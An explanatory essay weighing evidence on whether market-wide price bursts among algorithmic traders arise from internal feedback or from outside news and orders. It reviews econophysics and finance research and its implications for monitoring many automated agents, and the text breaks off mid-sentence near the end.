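# Do market-wide swings among algorithmic traders come from their own feedback or from outside orders, and what should monitors of many AI agents conclude?

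## How trading moves prices, and what counts as an outside cause

In stock and currency markets, computer programs now place, match and cancel a large part of the orders that set prices. Prices in these markets stay quiet for long stretches, then move sharply in bursts that come at irregular intervals. Researchers disagree about what causes the bursts. Some attribute them to traders reacting to each other, so that one sale prompts the next. Others attribute them to news and orders from outside the market. A third group holds that both are needed.

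The disagreement has practical consequences for anyone who monitors many automated agents. Suppose a thousand programs sell within the same second. If each sold because earlier sales had pushed the price down, then slowing the programs or weakening their reactions should shrink the next episode. If they all sold on the same piece of news, those measures would mostly delay the selling. Trading is too fast for anyone to tell which is happening by watching. *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2023) puts the median gap between trades in 30 large US stocks at about 694 microseconds in 2018–19, against 23.1 seconds in the mid-1990s. Monitors therefore have to work from records and understand what can be learned from them.

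### From orders to prices

*Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) reports that more than half of the world's financial markets match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, which is a list of standing offers. A trader who is willing to wait adds to the list with a limit order, which names a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. A trader who wants to trade at once sends a market order, which is matched with the best offers available. Traders can also cancel waiting orders. The stream of all these orders is called the order flow. A market is liquid if a trade of a given size moves the price only a little. Limit orders generally add liquidity, while market orders and cancellations remove it (*Studies of the limit order book around large price changes*, 2009).

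In a made-up order book, sellers offer 200 shares at $10.00, 300 at $10.01 and 500 at $10.05. A market order to buy 600 shares takes the first two offers and 100 shares of the third. The lowest asking price rises five cents to $10.05, even though nobody has learned anything new about the company. If the seller at $10.01 had cancelled a moment earlier, an order for just 200 shares would have raised the price by the same amount.

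Price impact is the change in price that an order of a given size produces. It grows less than proportionally with order size. *Order book approach to price impact* also found that order flow tends to move opposite to price changes, which makes the measured impact much smaller than the impact calculated from the standing offers.

The cause of price impact is less settled than the example suggests. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo, 2008) distinguishes three explanations. A purchase may signal private information, leading other traders to revise their valuations. The buyer may have correctly forecast a rise that would have happened anyway. Or the extra demand may itself push up the price, whatever the reason for the demand. All three produce the same short-run pattern of buying accompanied by rising prices, so a record of prices rising after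 purchases is weak evidence that the purchases moved them.

Buy orders tend to follow buy orders, and sell orders tend to follow sell orders, over weeks or even months. Bouchaud and colleagues argue that the main cause is order splitting rather than imitation. A large fund that wants more shares than the order book can supply splits its order into many small ones and submits them gradually. Someone who sees only anonymous orders cannot tell whether a run of purchases comes from many traders following each other or from one buyer splitting a large order.

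### Heavy tails and slow memory

The usual measure of a price move is the logarithmic return, r = ln P(t + Δt) − ln P(t), where P is the price and Δt the time window. A rise from $100 to $101 gives a return of 0.00995, or about 1%. Volatility is the typical size of returns regardless of direction, and its simplest measure is the absolute return |r|.

In 2001 the mathematician Rama Cont listed eleven statistical regularities, known as stylized facts, that seemed to hold across markets. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues found clear support for eight of them in their 2018–19 data. Safari, Janisch and Lehéricy (2025), in *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years*, found support for seven in a much longer and more varied sample. Two of the facts supported by both studies matter most here.

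One is that returns have heavy tails, meaning that very large moves are far more common than under the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The chance of a move larger than x falls roughly as x<sup>−α</sup>, with α often close to 3. At α = 3, moves beyond four standard deviations are one eighth as common as moves beyond two, compared with about one seven-hundredth under a normal distribution. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites α estimates of 3.10 for gains and 2.84 for losses in five-minute stock returns, and *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) finds daily moves of the Dow Jones index from 1985 to 2025 consistent with an α of 3.

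The exact shape of the distribution is harder to determine. In *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?*, Boor, da Silva and colleagues (2026) compared a power law with a rival curve that covers the whole distribution. For US and Brazilian stocks, the power law fitted the extreme tail clearly better over windows of one to five minutes, but by 15 to 25 minutes the two were statistically indistinguishable. Over longer windows, returns look increasingly like a normal distribution. But US stock returns between one day's close and the next day's opening had especially heavy tails, with an exponent of about 2.1 on the scale used here. Boor and colleagues attribute this to information that builds up while the exchange is shut. That favours outside causes for at least some large moves, though related markets stay open overnight and traders react to each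 other there too.

The other regularity is that the sizes of price moves stay correlated for much longer than their directions. The direction of a move is almost useless for predicting later directions. *The statistical properties of the volatility of price fluctuations* (Liu, Gopikrishnan and colleagues, 1999) found that correlation between returns in the S&P 500 index decays with a characteristic time of about four minutes. Correlation between absolute returns fades roughly as the time lag raised to the power −γ, and Cont's typical range for γ is 0.2 to 0.4. Safari and colleagues estimated γ at 0.33 for returns within the day, 0.45 for daily returns, 0.38 for monthly returns and 0.28 for cryptocurrencies.

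An exponent of 0.3 means that the correlation halves each time the lag grows tenfold. An exponential decay that also halved between lag 1 and lag 10 would halve ten more times by lag 100. Correlation that fades so slowly that it has no typical duration is called long-range dependence. Researchers still dispute whether markets have it in the strict sense, because the strict definition concerns arbitrarily long lags and every record is finite. Gontis (2016), in *Interplay between endogenous and exogenous fluctuations in financial markets*, notes that econometricians tend to think statistics alone cannot settle the question. He also shows that a process whose next step depends only on its present state can produce similarly slow decay over a wide range of lags, so slow decay does not imply that any trader remembers past events.

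Much of the modelling literature describes the same property through the power spectrum. One can write any series of values as a sum of slow and fast waves, and the power spectrum gives the strength, or power, of the waves at each frequency f. If successive values are unrelated, the spectrum is flat. If slow swings dominate, it rises towards low frequencies, often as 1/f<sup>β</sup>. The exponent β measures how steep the rise is. At β = 0 the spectrum is flat, and at β = 1 halving the frequency doubles the power.

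Liu and colleagues computed this spectrum for absolute returns of the S&P 500 from 1984 to 1996. They first removed the regular daily pattern, because trading is busier near the opening and the close, which would create false correlations. They found an exponent of 0.31 for swings faster than about one and a half trading days and 0.90 for slower ones. For individual companies, the exponents were 0.20 and 0.50. Where a single power law holds, β = 1 − γ, so the index's 0.90 corresponds to a correlation that barely fades. Gontis puts the typical exponents at about 0.3 and 0.7. His model, which requires both herding traders and outside noise, has to reproduce both exponents at once.

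### Waiting times between large moves

A volatility return interval is the waiting time between one price move larger than a chosen threshold and the next. ("Return" here means recurrence, not profit.) The calculation is short enough to do by hand. Take ten invented daily moves, with each size in standard deviations and the sign dropped:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
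| Size of move | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.1 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the large moves fall on days 2, 3, 5 and 10. The intervals between them are 1, 2 and 5 days, with a mean of about 2.7. With a threshold of 2, day 3 drops out, and the intervals are 3 and 5 days, with a mean of 4. Dividing each interval by the mean for its threshold gives 0.4, 0.75 and 1.9 for the first threshold and 0.75 and 1.25 for the second, which puts the two sets of intervals on a common scale.

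Yamasaki, Muchnik and colleagues (2005), in *Scaling and memory in volatility return intervals in financial markets*, measured the intervals between price moves above a given threshold in daily records of seven stock series and seven currency pairs. When they divided the intervals by the mean for each threshold, the distributions for different thresholds fell onto nearly the same curve. The probability of an interval τ at threshold q is P<sub>q</sub>(τ) = (1/⟨τ⟩) f(τ/⟨τ⟩), where ⟨τ⟩ is the mean interval at that threshold and f is the common curve. For intervals longer than the mean, f falls off roughly as the inverse square. Very large moves are too rare to study directly, but the common curve lets an analyst estimate their spacing from the spacing of moderate ones.

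Yamasaki and colleagues then shuffled the daily moves, which kept every move but removed any pattern in their order. The curve of waits became a plain exponential, as independent events would produce, while the real data had more very short and very long waits. The real waits also came in runs. For IBM shares from 1984 to 2004, with a threshold that gave a mean wait of ten days, short waits tended to follow short ones and long waits tended to follow long ones. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues found similar bunching within the day. They counted the most extreme 1% of one-minute returns in each half hour, and the variance of the count was 2.6 to 4.7 times its mean, depending on the stock. The ratio would be about 1 if the extreme returns arrived independently.

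Wang, Weber and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical regularities in the return intervals of volatility*, extended the common curve to thresholds from 0.6 to 15 standard deviations and to windows from one minute to a full trading day. The curve is an approximation, and *Indication of multiscaling in the volatility return intervals of stock markets* (2007) reports systematic deviations from it. Gontis, Havlin and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic Model of Financial Markets Reproducing Scaling and Memory*, obtained an exponent of 3/2 where Yamasaki and colleagues had 2, and attributed the difference to how each group normalized returns and chose thresholds. General theory also gives an exponent of 3/2 for the time a one-dimensional random process takes to return to a level, so reproducing that exponent does not show that a model has identified why markets behave as they do.

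The shuffling test has a similar limit. It shows that the order of events matters, but not where that order came from. Bunched moves could come from traders triggering each other's trades or from a market passively passing on bunched news.

### Where the inside ends

Endogenous feedback is activity that participants produce by reacting to earlier activity inside the system, such as selling because the price has just fallen. Bouchaud and colleagues give a minimal example. One trader buys on real news and the price rises by f. Another overestimates how much the first trader knew and buys until the total rise is a times f. If the same mistake is repeated, the total rise becomes a<sup>2</sup> times f, and so on. If a is 1.2 and the news justified a $1 rise, after ten such mistakes the price is more than $6 above its starting point, with no further news.

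Exogenous information is news or data whose arrival does not depend on what happens inside the system. Exogenous order flow is the buy and sell orders that traders place for reasons unrelated to recent trading, such as a pension fund selling shares to pay its members. Agents can also move together because of a common cause, which is a shared model, prompt, data feed or rule that makes them act alike without reacting to one another.

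Under all of these definitions, whether a cause is outside the system depends on what the system includes. Suppose a fund sells two million shares on a Tuesday morning because its investors want their money back. An analyst who studies one day at a time would call the sale exogenous order flow, because nothing in Tuesday's trading prompted it. But suppose the investors asked for their money because share prices fell last month. If the system includes those investors and the record covers both months, the same sale is endogenous feedback, because a fall in price led to selling that pushes the price down again. News can also come from inside or outside the system. A report of strong company earnings usually comes from outside the market, while a headline about plunging shares results from the trading it describes.

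A workable test is whether the order would still have arrived if earlier events inside the boundary had gone differently. The fund would still have sold if Tuesday morning's trades had been different, but probably not if last month's fall hadn't happened.

Published models do not always agree on what counts as an outside cause, even when the same researcher builds them. In the 2015 model of Gontis and colleagues, each short-term return is the product of a slowly changing volatility, which the traders' behaviour determines, and a fast random term. They call the random term exogenous noise and define it as fluctuations in order flow. In 2016 Gontis kept essentially the same equation but defined the noise as fluctuations in information flow, order flow or both. The mathematics works under either definition because "exogenous" there means whatever the equations for the traders leave out. Bouchaud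 and colleagues write that swings in supply and demand "may or may not be exogenous", and that the origin makes no difference for their purposes.

It does matter to a monitor, because a limit on Tuesday's trading programs would not have stopped the fund's investors from withdrawing. If two monitors draw the system's boundary in different places, one could call that sale an outside shock and the other feedback, and both would be right about the system they chose to watch.

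## The view that markets mostly move themselves

The case for endogenous feedback rests partly on evidence that share prices move far more than outside information warrants.

### Prices against dividends

In the standard theory, a share is worth the dividends it will pay, with later dividends discounted because investors would rather have money sooner. Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, worked out what US shares had been worth in hindsight, using the dividends that companies went on to pay. Call this hindsight value V and the market price P. If P is the best possible forecast of V, the forecast error V − P must be uncorrelated with P, because investors could use any correlation to improve the forecast. The variances then add up:

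var(V) = var(P) + var(V − P)

Since a variance cannot be negative, prices should vary no more than hindsight values. Shiller found that they varied much more. For the Standard and Poor's index from 1871 to 1979, adjusted for inflation and long-run growth, the standard deviation was 50.12 for prices and 8.97 for hindsight values. For a fixed portfolio of 30 Dow Jones shares from 1928 to 1979, the figures were 355.9 and 26.8. Prices were thus five to thirteen times too variable. The Great Depression explains little of the gap, because dividends on the Standard and Poor's shares fell only 10 to 25% below their long-run path, and only for a few years. Anghel and Caraiani, in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*, repeated the test on data from 1963 to 2018 and found a smaller but still large excess.

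The main objection is that Shiller's calculation holds the discount rate constant. A share that pays $5 a year forever is worth $100 to investors who require a 5% return and $62.50 to investors who require 8%. Its price can therefore fall by more than a third with no change in expected dividends. Shiller replied by calculating that, to account for the Standard and Poor's prices, the real discount rate would have to range from about −3.9% to 13.5%, even on assumptions that favour the theory. He considered such swings too large to believe.

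Later work suggests that required returns vary a lot, though not mainly because of interest rates. *What Moves the Stock and Bond Markets?* (Campbell and Ammer, 1991) found that real interest rates had little effect on monthly US stock returns after the war. News about future excess returns, the extra return investors expect from shares, mattered most. *Origins of Stock Market Fluctuations* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2014) likewise attributes most short-run variation to changes in investors' willingness to bear risk that are independent of the state of the economy.

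This weakens Shiller's reply, but it doesn't settle where the swings come from. Investors may become cautious because a war has started, or because prices have just fallen. The second case would be feedback, but it would still look like a change in the discount rate.

Frydman, Goldberg and Mangee (2015), in *New Evidence for the Present-Value Model of Stock Prices*, object to a different assumption, that investors forecast as a rational-expectations model prescribes. Without it, they found that news about fundamentals largely drives prices. Shiller's result is therefore strong evidence against one theory of prices, but much weaker evidence that traders are reacting to each other.

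### News against price moves

In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988) built statistical forecasts of seven monthly series, including dividends, industrial production, inflation and interest rates, and treated the forecast errors as news. From 1926 to 1985, this news explained a little under a fifth of the variance of monthly US stock returns. Investors often learn about the economy before the statistics come out, so Cutler and colleagues also added economic figures for the same month and the next two, which raised the share to between 29% and 39%. These higher figures may overstate the effect of news, because a fall in share prices can itself reduce later production.

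Economic statistics leave out wars and elections, so Cutler and colleagues also examined 49 major events from 1941 to 1987. Each was the lead story in the *New York Times*, and the paper's business pages linked it to the market. The Standard and Poor's index moved by an average of 1.46% on those days, compared with 0.56% on all days. Each event day contributed about as much variance as 6.4 ordinary days. But there was only about one event a year, so all 49 account for roughly 3% of the variance over the period. Many of the largest daily moves also had no obvious news behind them.

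Perhaps the important news was private, or researchers failed to measure it. Cutler and colleagues doubt this, because news big enough to move the whole market should leave traces in statistics or press reports. *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics" (2026)* argues instead that if the news is too small or obscure to find, what matters is the state of the market when it arrives, including how much traders have borrowed and how many offers are waiting. That is a good reason to study amplifiers, but it means that something outside the market may still have started the move.

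### Thin markets and loosely anchored prices

Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, a physicist at the investment firm Capital Fund Management, has made the most detailed case that markets generate their own volatility. In *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010), he points out that even heavily traded markets are thin. At any moment, the order book for a large US company holds offers worth about 1% of a day's trading, or one hundred-thousandth of the company's value. Buying 1% of the company would take at least about a thousand trades. Because trading is anonymous, nobody can tell which trades reflect real knowledge, so prices respond to all of them.

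Bouchaud also thinks that fundamental value is too uncertain to keep prices close to it. He follows the economist Fischer Black, who suggested that the price in an efficient market is within a factor of two of the correct one. On that view, a share worth $100 could trade anywhere between $50 and $200 before its value had much effect on the price, and that effect would take months or years.

Bouchaud's evidence includes the way prices behave between announcements. Volatility measured over very short periods is close to what one would expect from volatility measured over weeks, which means that little of the short-term movement reverses. If news caused most price movement, prices would stay roughly level until the next item arrived, and any movement caused by uninformed traders would soon reverse. Bouchaud also separated the volatility of individual trades into a part linked to price impact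 and a part linked to news, and the news part was very small.

Bouchaud compares markets to a magnet in a slowly changing field or a material under slowly increasing strain, both of which respond in bursts because their parts push on each other. In this picture, news mostly "stirs" the market by changing how much people want to buy and sell. Didier Sornette, a physicist known for explaining crashes as the end of a long build-up of imitation, takes the same view. Bouchaud cites a 2003 article by Sornette, Yannick Malevergne and Jean-François Muzy which found that volatility dies down differently after outside shocks than after self-generated ones, though the article covered very few news events.

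Bouchaud uses "endogenous" more broadly than a monitor would want to. He contrasts price moves that come from news with those that come from trading, so he counts moves caused by outside orders as endogenous. He attributes most market activity to the slow execution of large orders. His evidence that trades matter more than news is fairly strong, but some of those trades are not reactions to other traders. To show that feedback dominates, one also has to show that trades cause further trades.

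### How a loop enlarges a shock

Suppose bad news lowers a price by $1. Traders respond by selling, and for every dollar of the fall they have just seen, their selling lowers the price by a further g dollars. The number g is the gain of the loop. At g = 0.8, the first response lowers the price by 80 cents, the response to that by 64 cents, and the next by about 51 cents. The total fall is

1 + g + g<sup>2</sup> + g<sup>3</sup> + … = 1/(1 − g)

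which comes to $5. The multiplier rises quickly as g approaches 1. It is 10 at g = 0.9 and 20 at g = 0.95, and at g = 1 or above the fall never settles. Cutting g from 0.8 to 0.6 would halve the total fall, to $2.50. Researchers have tried to estimate a close relative of g, the branching ratio, from records of trades.

In this example, feedback accounts for $4 of the $5 fall. But the price would not have fallen without the news, because a loop with g below 1 only amplifies moves that start outside it. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still give very different answers if one is asked how large the feedback was and the other is asked what started the fall.

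A constant gain could explain why prices move too much, but not why moves come in bursts. If feedback were the whole explanation for the excess movement, a g of about 0.82 would produce Shiller's ratio for the Standard and Poor's index. But if every shock grows fivefold and the responses finish quickly, unrelated shocks produce larger but still unrelated moves. Bursts require either shocks that come close together or a gain that changes over time. If g is 0.5 on calm days and 0.9 on nervous ones, a $1 shock moves the price by $2 on a calm day and $10 on a nervous one.

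### Four sources of feedback

One reason the gain might change is that traders change strategies. In Lux and Marchesi's model (*Scaling and Criticality in a Stochastic Multi-Agent Model of a Financial Market*, 1998), fundamentalists buy when the price is below their estimate of value and sell when it is above. Chartists follow price trends and the mood of other chartists. Traders tend to switch to whichever approach is more profitable.

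When the price is close to value, neither approach has an advantage, so the mix of traders drifts at random. Eventually there are too many chartists for the fundamentalists to hold the price steady. A small rise then attracts buyers, who push the price higher. Once the price is far from value, betting on its return looks profitable again, so traders switch back to the fundamentalist approach and the market calms down.

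Lux and Marchesi fed this model news that had no bunching or memory. The simulated returns still had heavy tails, with an exponent of about 2.6. Volatility had a long memory, equivalent to a γ of about 0.3, within the range for real markets. However, *Price Drops, Fluctuations, and Correlation in a Multi-Agent Model of Stock Markets* reports an independent simulation with 500 traders in which the memory faded exponentially, much faster than in real data.

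The bursts also depend on the number of traders. Lux and Alfarano (2016) explain in *Financial power laws* that in a very large population the random switches average out and the bursts disappear. Modellers can restore them by making each trader respond more strongly to the crowd as the population grows. Lux and Alfarano suggest that faster communication might justify this, but it is an extra assumption.

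Imitation can produce large moves even if nobody changes strategy. *Herd behavior and aggregate fluctuations in financial markets* (Cont and Bouchaud, 2000) links pairs of traders at random, so that each trader has c links on average. Traders connected directly or through others form a cluster, whose members buy, sell or stay out together. The average cluster size is of order 1/(1 − c), which has the same form as the loop multiplier. As c approaches 1, a few clusters become very large, and the price jumps whenever one of them trades.

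Cont and Bouchaud measure the effect with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and rises as extreme moves become more common. With c = 0.9 and 1,000 orders in a period, excess kurtosis is about 10, similar to what they report for active markets over tens of minutes. With c = 0.8, their formula gives only about 1. So c must stay close to 1 for the model to match active markets, and the model doesn't explain why c would. The model also has no memory, so large moves do not bunch together. Its tail exponent is 1.5, which Cont and Bouchaud thought close to the real value, but researchers have since settled on about 3.

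The model is also ambiguous about why traders act alike. Cont and Bouchaud say that a cluster could be a group of traders who imitate each other or a group of investors whose money is in the same fund, and the equations are the same in both cases. Investors in the same fund act alike because of a common cause, so telling them to stop watching each other would change nothing.

Borrowing creates feedback even when traders don't copy each other. Suppose a lender lets a fund hold shares worth up to five times the fund's own money. The fund has $100 million, so it borrows $400 million and holds $500 million of shares. If the shares fall by 5%, they are worth $475 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $75 million. It can now hold only $375 million of shares, so it has to sell $100 million of them in a falling market, even if its managers think the shares are cheap.

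Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility*, modeled a market with this kind of forced selling. The funds steady prices until they reach their borrowing limit, and then make falls worse. Without borrowing, the model does not produce heavy tails.

A newer simulation supports only half of the claim in the paper's title. In *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026), higher leverage produced heavier tails in a market where fundamental value had little pull on prices. The tail exponent, which is lower when tails are heavier, fell from 6.5 at zero leverage to 3.3 at a leverage of 8 and 2.3 at 12. But leverage had almost no effect on volatility clustering. Clustering roughly doubled when the pull of fundamental value weakened, even without borrowing, and it had only a short memory.

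The last source of feedback is the order book. When prices become volatile, traders who post standing offers are more likely to trade at an outdated price, so they cancel offers or widen the spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices. Each trade then moves the price further, which makes the market more volatile still. Normally, a run of purchases attracts new offers to sell, which counteracts the price move. Bouchaud suggests that prices jump when those new offers don't arrive in time. He also thinks this feedback between spreads and volatility could explain the long memory of volatility, since the market can settle at almost any level of volatility as long as the spread adjusts.

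*Endogenous Liquidity Crises* (Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2019) reports market data showing that liquidity tends to fall after volatile periods and price trends. Fosset and colleagues then simulated an order book with this response built in. With weak feedback the market stayed stable, but beyond a certain strength a liquidity crisis was certain to happen. Real markets are usually calm but have occasional crises, so the simple version of the model fits only if they sit just below that threshold, or if the feedback sometimes becomes strong enough to cross it. The paper also describes a nonlinear version in which occasional crises occur even when the market is not close to a threshold.

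This mechanism has better direct support than imitation clusters or strategy switching, because Fosset and colleagues measured the drop in liquidity instead of assuming it. But traders might cancel their offers because of the same news that moved the price, and then part of the measured response would not be feedback.

### Why matching the data is weak evidence

Strategy switching, imitation and forced selling all produce heavy tails, so an analyst who finds heavy tails in real data cannot tell which of them is at work, or whether there is any feedback at all. Shiller gives an example without feedback, in which dividends follow a normal distribution and investors learn about them only occasionally, at random. Prices move when information arrives and stay still otherwise. If information arrives in one period out of n, the kurtosis of prices is n times that of a normal distribution. With information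 in roughly one period out of four, excess kurtosis is about 10, the same as in Cont and Bouchaud's model at c = 0.9, where imitation is widespread.

Volatility clustering has the same problem. Cont (2005) reviews several explanations for it, some based on how traders behave and some on how news arrives. Bouchaud argues that the statistics are too similar across stocks, currencies and other assets to come from the particular news about each one. That counts against explanations tied to one kind of asset. But anything else that markets have in common could also produce the similarity, including a few investors whose orders are much larger than everyone else's.

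Statistical tests are also easier to pass than they seem. Alfarano and Lux (2007), in *A noise trader model as a generator of apparent financial power laws and long memory*, simulated a herding model that mathematically cannot have true power laws or true long memory. The usual tests indicated both, with exponents in the range of real data. Modellers can also adjust their assumptions until the output looks right. Lux and Alfarano describe one strategy-switching model that needs a random outside term almost as large as the fundamentalists' average demand, and much of the model's realism may come from that noise.

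These simulations show that feedback can be enough to produce bursts in prices. Lux and Marchesi put in news without bursts and got prices with bursts. Whether real bursts arise in the same way depends on whether the model's assumptions hold in real markets, and some do not. Bouchaud noted that most of the models available in 2010 assumed that price impact is permanent and proportional to order size, while measured impact fades and grows less than proportionally. He also conceded that nobody had yet turned his own account into a model that could predict the shape of the tails or the memory of volatility.

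A better test would look for effects that differ between the mechanisms. If forced selling drives the bursts, they should be worse when funds are close to their borrowing limits. If withdrawn liquidity drives them, standing offers should disappear before the largest moves. If strategy switching drives them, individual traders should start following trends as a burst builds. These checks require records of borrowing, standing offers and individual accounts, because prices alone could look the same in all three cases.

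## The view that news and outside orders do most of the work

The opposing view is that most price movement starts outside the market, with new information or with orders that traders place for their own reasons. These two causes need separate evidence, because a pension fund can push prices down by selling shares even when the sale reveals nothing new about the companies.

### Finding the news that matters

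Early studies may have found little news behind price moves because they treated all news alike. In 1988 the economist Richard Roll reported little visible connection between company news and share prices. If such news moves a company's shares, general market moves should explain less of their price changes on days with news than on days without it, but Roll found hardly any difference.

But newspapers and newswires carry many stories that have no bearing on what a company is worth. In *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues (2013) used text analysis to sort stories by type and tone, then picked out the relevant ones. Prices were more than twice as volatile on days with relevant news as on other days, according to a summary by the NBER, a US economics research organization.

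In 2019 the same researchers found, in *Information, trading, and volatility*, that such news accounts for 49.6% of a share's own volatility overnight and 12.4% during trading hours. A share's own volatility is the part it does not have in common with the market.

The overnight figure is strong evidence that news matters, but it is less useful for explaining what happens while algorithms trade. Relevant news left almost seven eighths of the movement unexplained during trading hours, when traders can most easily react to each other. The figures also describe single companies and exclude the market-wide part of each move.

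### Separating information from noise

Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in a paper also titled *What moves stock prices?*, inferred information from how long a price change lasts rather than by reading the news. They used daily data on all common stocks on the three main US exchanges from 1960 to 2015, and analysed each stock separately for each year.

Brogaard and colleagues use a vector autoregression, a statistical model that here predicts the market's return, net buying of the stock, and the stock's own return from the previous five days' values of all three. Whatever the model fails to predict counts as a shock. They then trace the stock's price for 15 trading days after each kind of shock, counting the lasting part of the response as information and the temporary part as noise. In their example, a burst of buying raises a price by 0.90% on the first day, but the price later settles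 0.45% above where it started, so half of the first day's rise counts as information and half as noise.

| Component | How the method identifies it | Share of daily variance |
|---|---|---|
| Public information about the company | Lasting price changes left over after allowing for the market and for net buying | 37% |
| Private information about the company | Lasting effect of unexpected net buying or selling | 24% |
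| Market-wide information | Lasting effect of unexpected market moves | 8% |
| Noise | Temporary departures from the settled price | 31% |

Information accounts for 69% of the daily variance of a typical stock. Noise grew from the 1970s to the mid-1990s, then declined sharply as trading became cheaper. Within the day, however, Brogaard and colleagues put noise at 82% of variance, extrapolating from research on 1989 data.

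The split between public and private information is uncertain. The model assumes that buying can move a price on the same day, but a price move cannot cause buying until the next day. Brogaard and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption overstates the role of trading, and therefore of private information.

A bigger problem is that a price change can last without having an outside cause. If traders push each other to a new price and it stays there for three weeks, the method counts the move as information. Bouchaud would expect many such moves, because his case for feedback rests partly on how little short-term movement reverses. The 69% is therefore an upper limit on what outside information explains, unless we assume that self-generated moves reverse quickly. It is also weak evidence about market-wide swings, because market-wide information accounted for only 8% of the variance of individual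 stocks, although that share rises in crises.

### Large investors and large moves

Outside orders can arrive without any news. In 2003 the economist Xavier Gabaix and three physicists proposed that the largest price moves come from the trades of the largest investors. Their 2006 paper *Institutional Investors and Stock Market Volatility* (Gabaix, Gopikrishnan and colleagues) sets out the full theory.

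Some funds are large compared with the daily trading in their market. At the end of 2000, the thirtieth-largest US fund held about 0.1% of the market. On a typical day, about 0.2% of a company's shares change hands. If that fund sold its whole holding in an average company, the sale would equal about half a day's trading in that company's shares.

In the theory behind the square-root law of price impact, a dealer sells shares to such a fund and then has to buy them back from other people. Buying back twice as many shares takes twice as long, and the price may rise in the meantime. Because the typical price change grows with the square root of time, the dealer charges a premium that grows with the square root of the order's size.

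A fund that buys V shares therefore pays a total premium proportional to V times √V, or V<sup>1.5</sup>. Gabaix and colleagues assume that each fund limits this cost to a fixed percentage of its assets, in case the idea behind the trade turns out to be worthless. V<sup>1.5</sup> is then proportional to the fund's size, S, so V is proportional to S<sup>2/3</sup>. A fund eight times larger trades four times as much and moves the price twice as far.

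The number of mutual funds above a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size, so funds eight times larger are one eighth as common. Price moves twice as large should therefore be one eighth as common, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 3. The same reasoning gives an exponent of 1.5 for the size of trades. For the 1,000 largest US stocks in 1994–95, the measured exponents were 3.1 for fifteen-minute returns and 1.53 for trades.

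The theory derives both numbers from the sizes of funds, which is an achievement, whereas Cont and Bouchaud's imitation model got the exponent for returns wrong. But it explains how large the moves are, not why they bunch together. Gabaix and colleagues suggest that bunching might follow if the desire to trade were correlated over time, and they leave this for later work.

It is also unclear whether the large trades are external. In the model, a fund trades when news or its own analysis suggests a share is mispriced, and that analysis could rely on recent prices. Gabaix and colleagues concede that orders and returns influence each other, and that this problem affects nearly all empirical studies of price impact, including theirs.

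### How one dollar of buying can add five

Outside orders move prices more when other investors don't readily take the other side. Gabaix and Koijen (2020), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, argue that many institutions can't, because their rules fix how much of their money they keep in shares. They call this the inelastic markets hypothesis, and estimate that investing $1 in the stock market raises its total value by about $5. To separate the effect of purchases on prices from the effect of prices on purchases, they use granular instrumental variables, a method that isolates changes in demand specific to individual large investors. These changes are unlikely to reflect whatever everyone else was responding to.

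A made-up market shows how a factor of five can arise. Suppose funds own all the shares, and each fund must keep 80% of its money in shares and 20% in cash. Together they hold $80 of shares and $20 of cash. A saver gives them $1 in cash, and they try to spend 80 cents of it on shares. But they can only buy from each other, so the cash stays in the group, which now holds $21. The funds meet the 80% rule again only when their shares are worth $84, so 80 cents of buying raises the market's value by $4, or five times as much.

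A feedback loop with a gain of 0.8 would also multiply a purchase by five, but here no fund buys because prices have risen. The funds sell a little as their shares gain value, and prices have to rise a long way before this selling matches the new demand. If a monitor saw the fivefold effect, mistook it for a loop and told the funds to react less to prices, the effect would grow.

Dividends provide some of the clearest evidence that orders without news can move the whole market. Chicago Booth's *Why are financial markets so volatile* reports Samuel Hartzmark and David Solomon's finding that, from 1926 to 2020, US shares tended to rise more on days with heavier dividend payouts. Companies announce dividends before they pay them, so investors learn nothing new from the payment itself, but some use the cash to buy shares.

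Most flows of money into the market have less obvious origins. In a 2021 version of their paper, Gabaix and Koijen say their theory replaces the mystery of market moves with the more manageable problem of what determines flows. If savers invest more after a good year for shares, then past prices partly determine flows.

### Why split orders have a long memory

Large orders might also explain why buying follows buying for so long. In *A theory for long-memory in supply and demand* (2005), Lillo, Mike and Farmer modelled a market in which traders don't imitate each other. A fixed number of large orders, N, are in progress at once. Each is randomly chosen to be a buy or a sell order and split into a random number of equal pieces. At every step, one order, picked at random, trades one piece. When an order is complete, a new one generated the same way replaces it.

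Suppose the share of orders longer than L pieces falls as L<sup>−a</sup>, where a is the tail exponent of order sizes. A trade picked at random probably belongs to a longer order than average, because an order of 1,000 pieces produces 1,000 times as many trades as an order of one piece. Weighting orders by length in this way lowers the exponent by one, so the share of trades that belong to orders longer than L falls more slowly, as L<sup>−(a−1)</sup>.

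A trade and the one τ trades later are correlated only to the extent that they may come from the same order, because different orders have unrelated directions. To produce both, an order must be long enough to still be in progress at the later trade, and the length it needs grows in proportion to τ. The correlation therefore fades at the same rate as the share of trades from orders longer than some multiple of τ, which falls as τ<sup>−(a−1)</sup>.

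With a = 1.5, only one order in 1,000 has more than 100 pieces, but those orders supply about a tenth of all trades. One order in a million has more than 10,000 pieces, and those orders still supply about a hundredth of all trades. The correlation fades as τ<sup>−0.5</sup>, so it takes a hundredfold increase in the lag to reduce it tenfold. The full formula for long lags is

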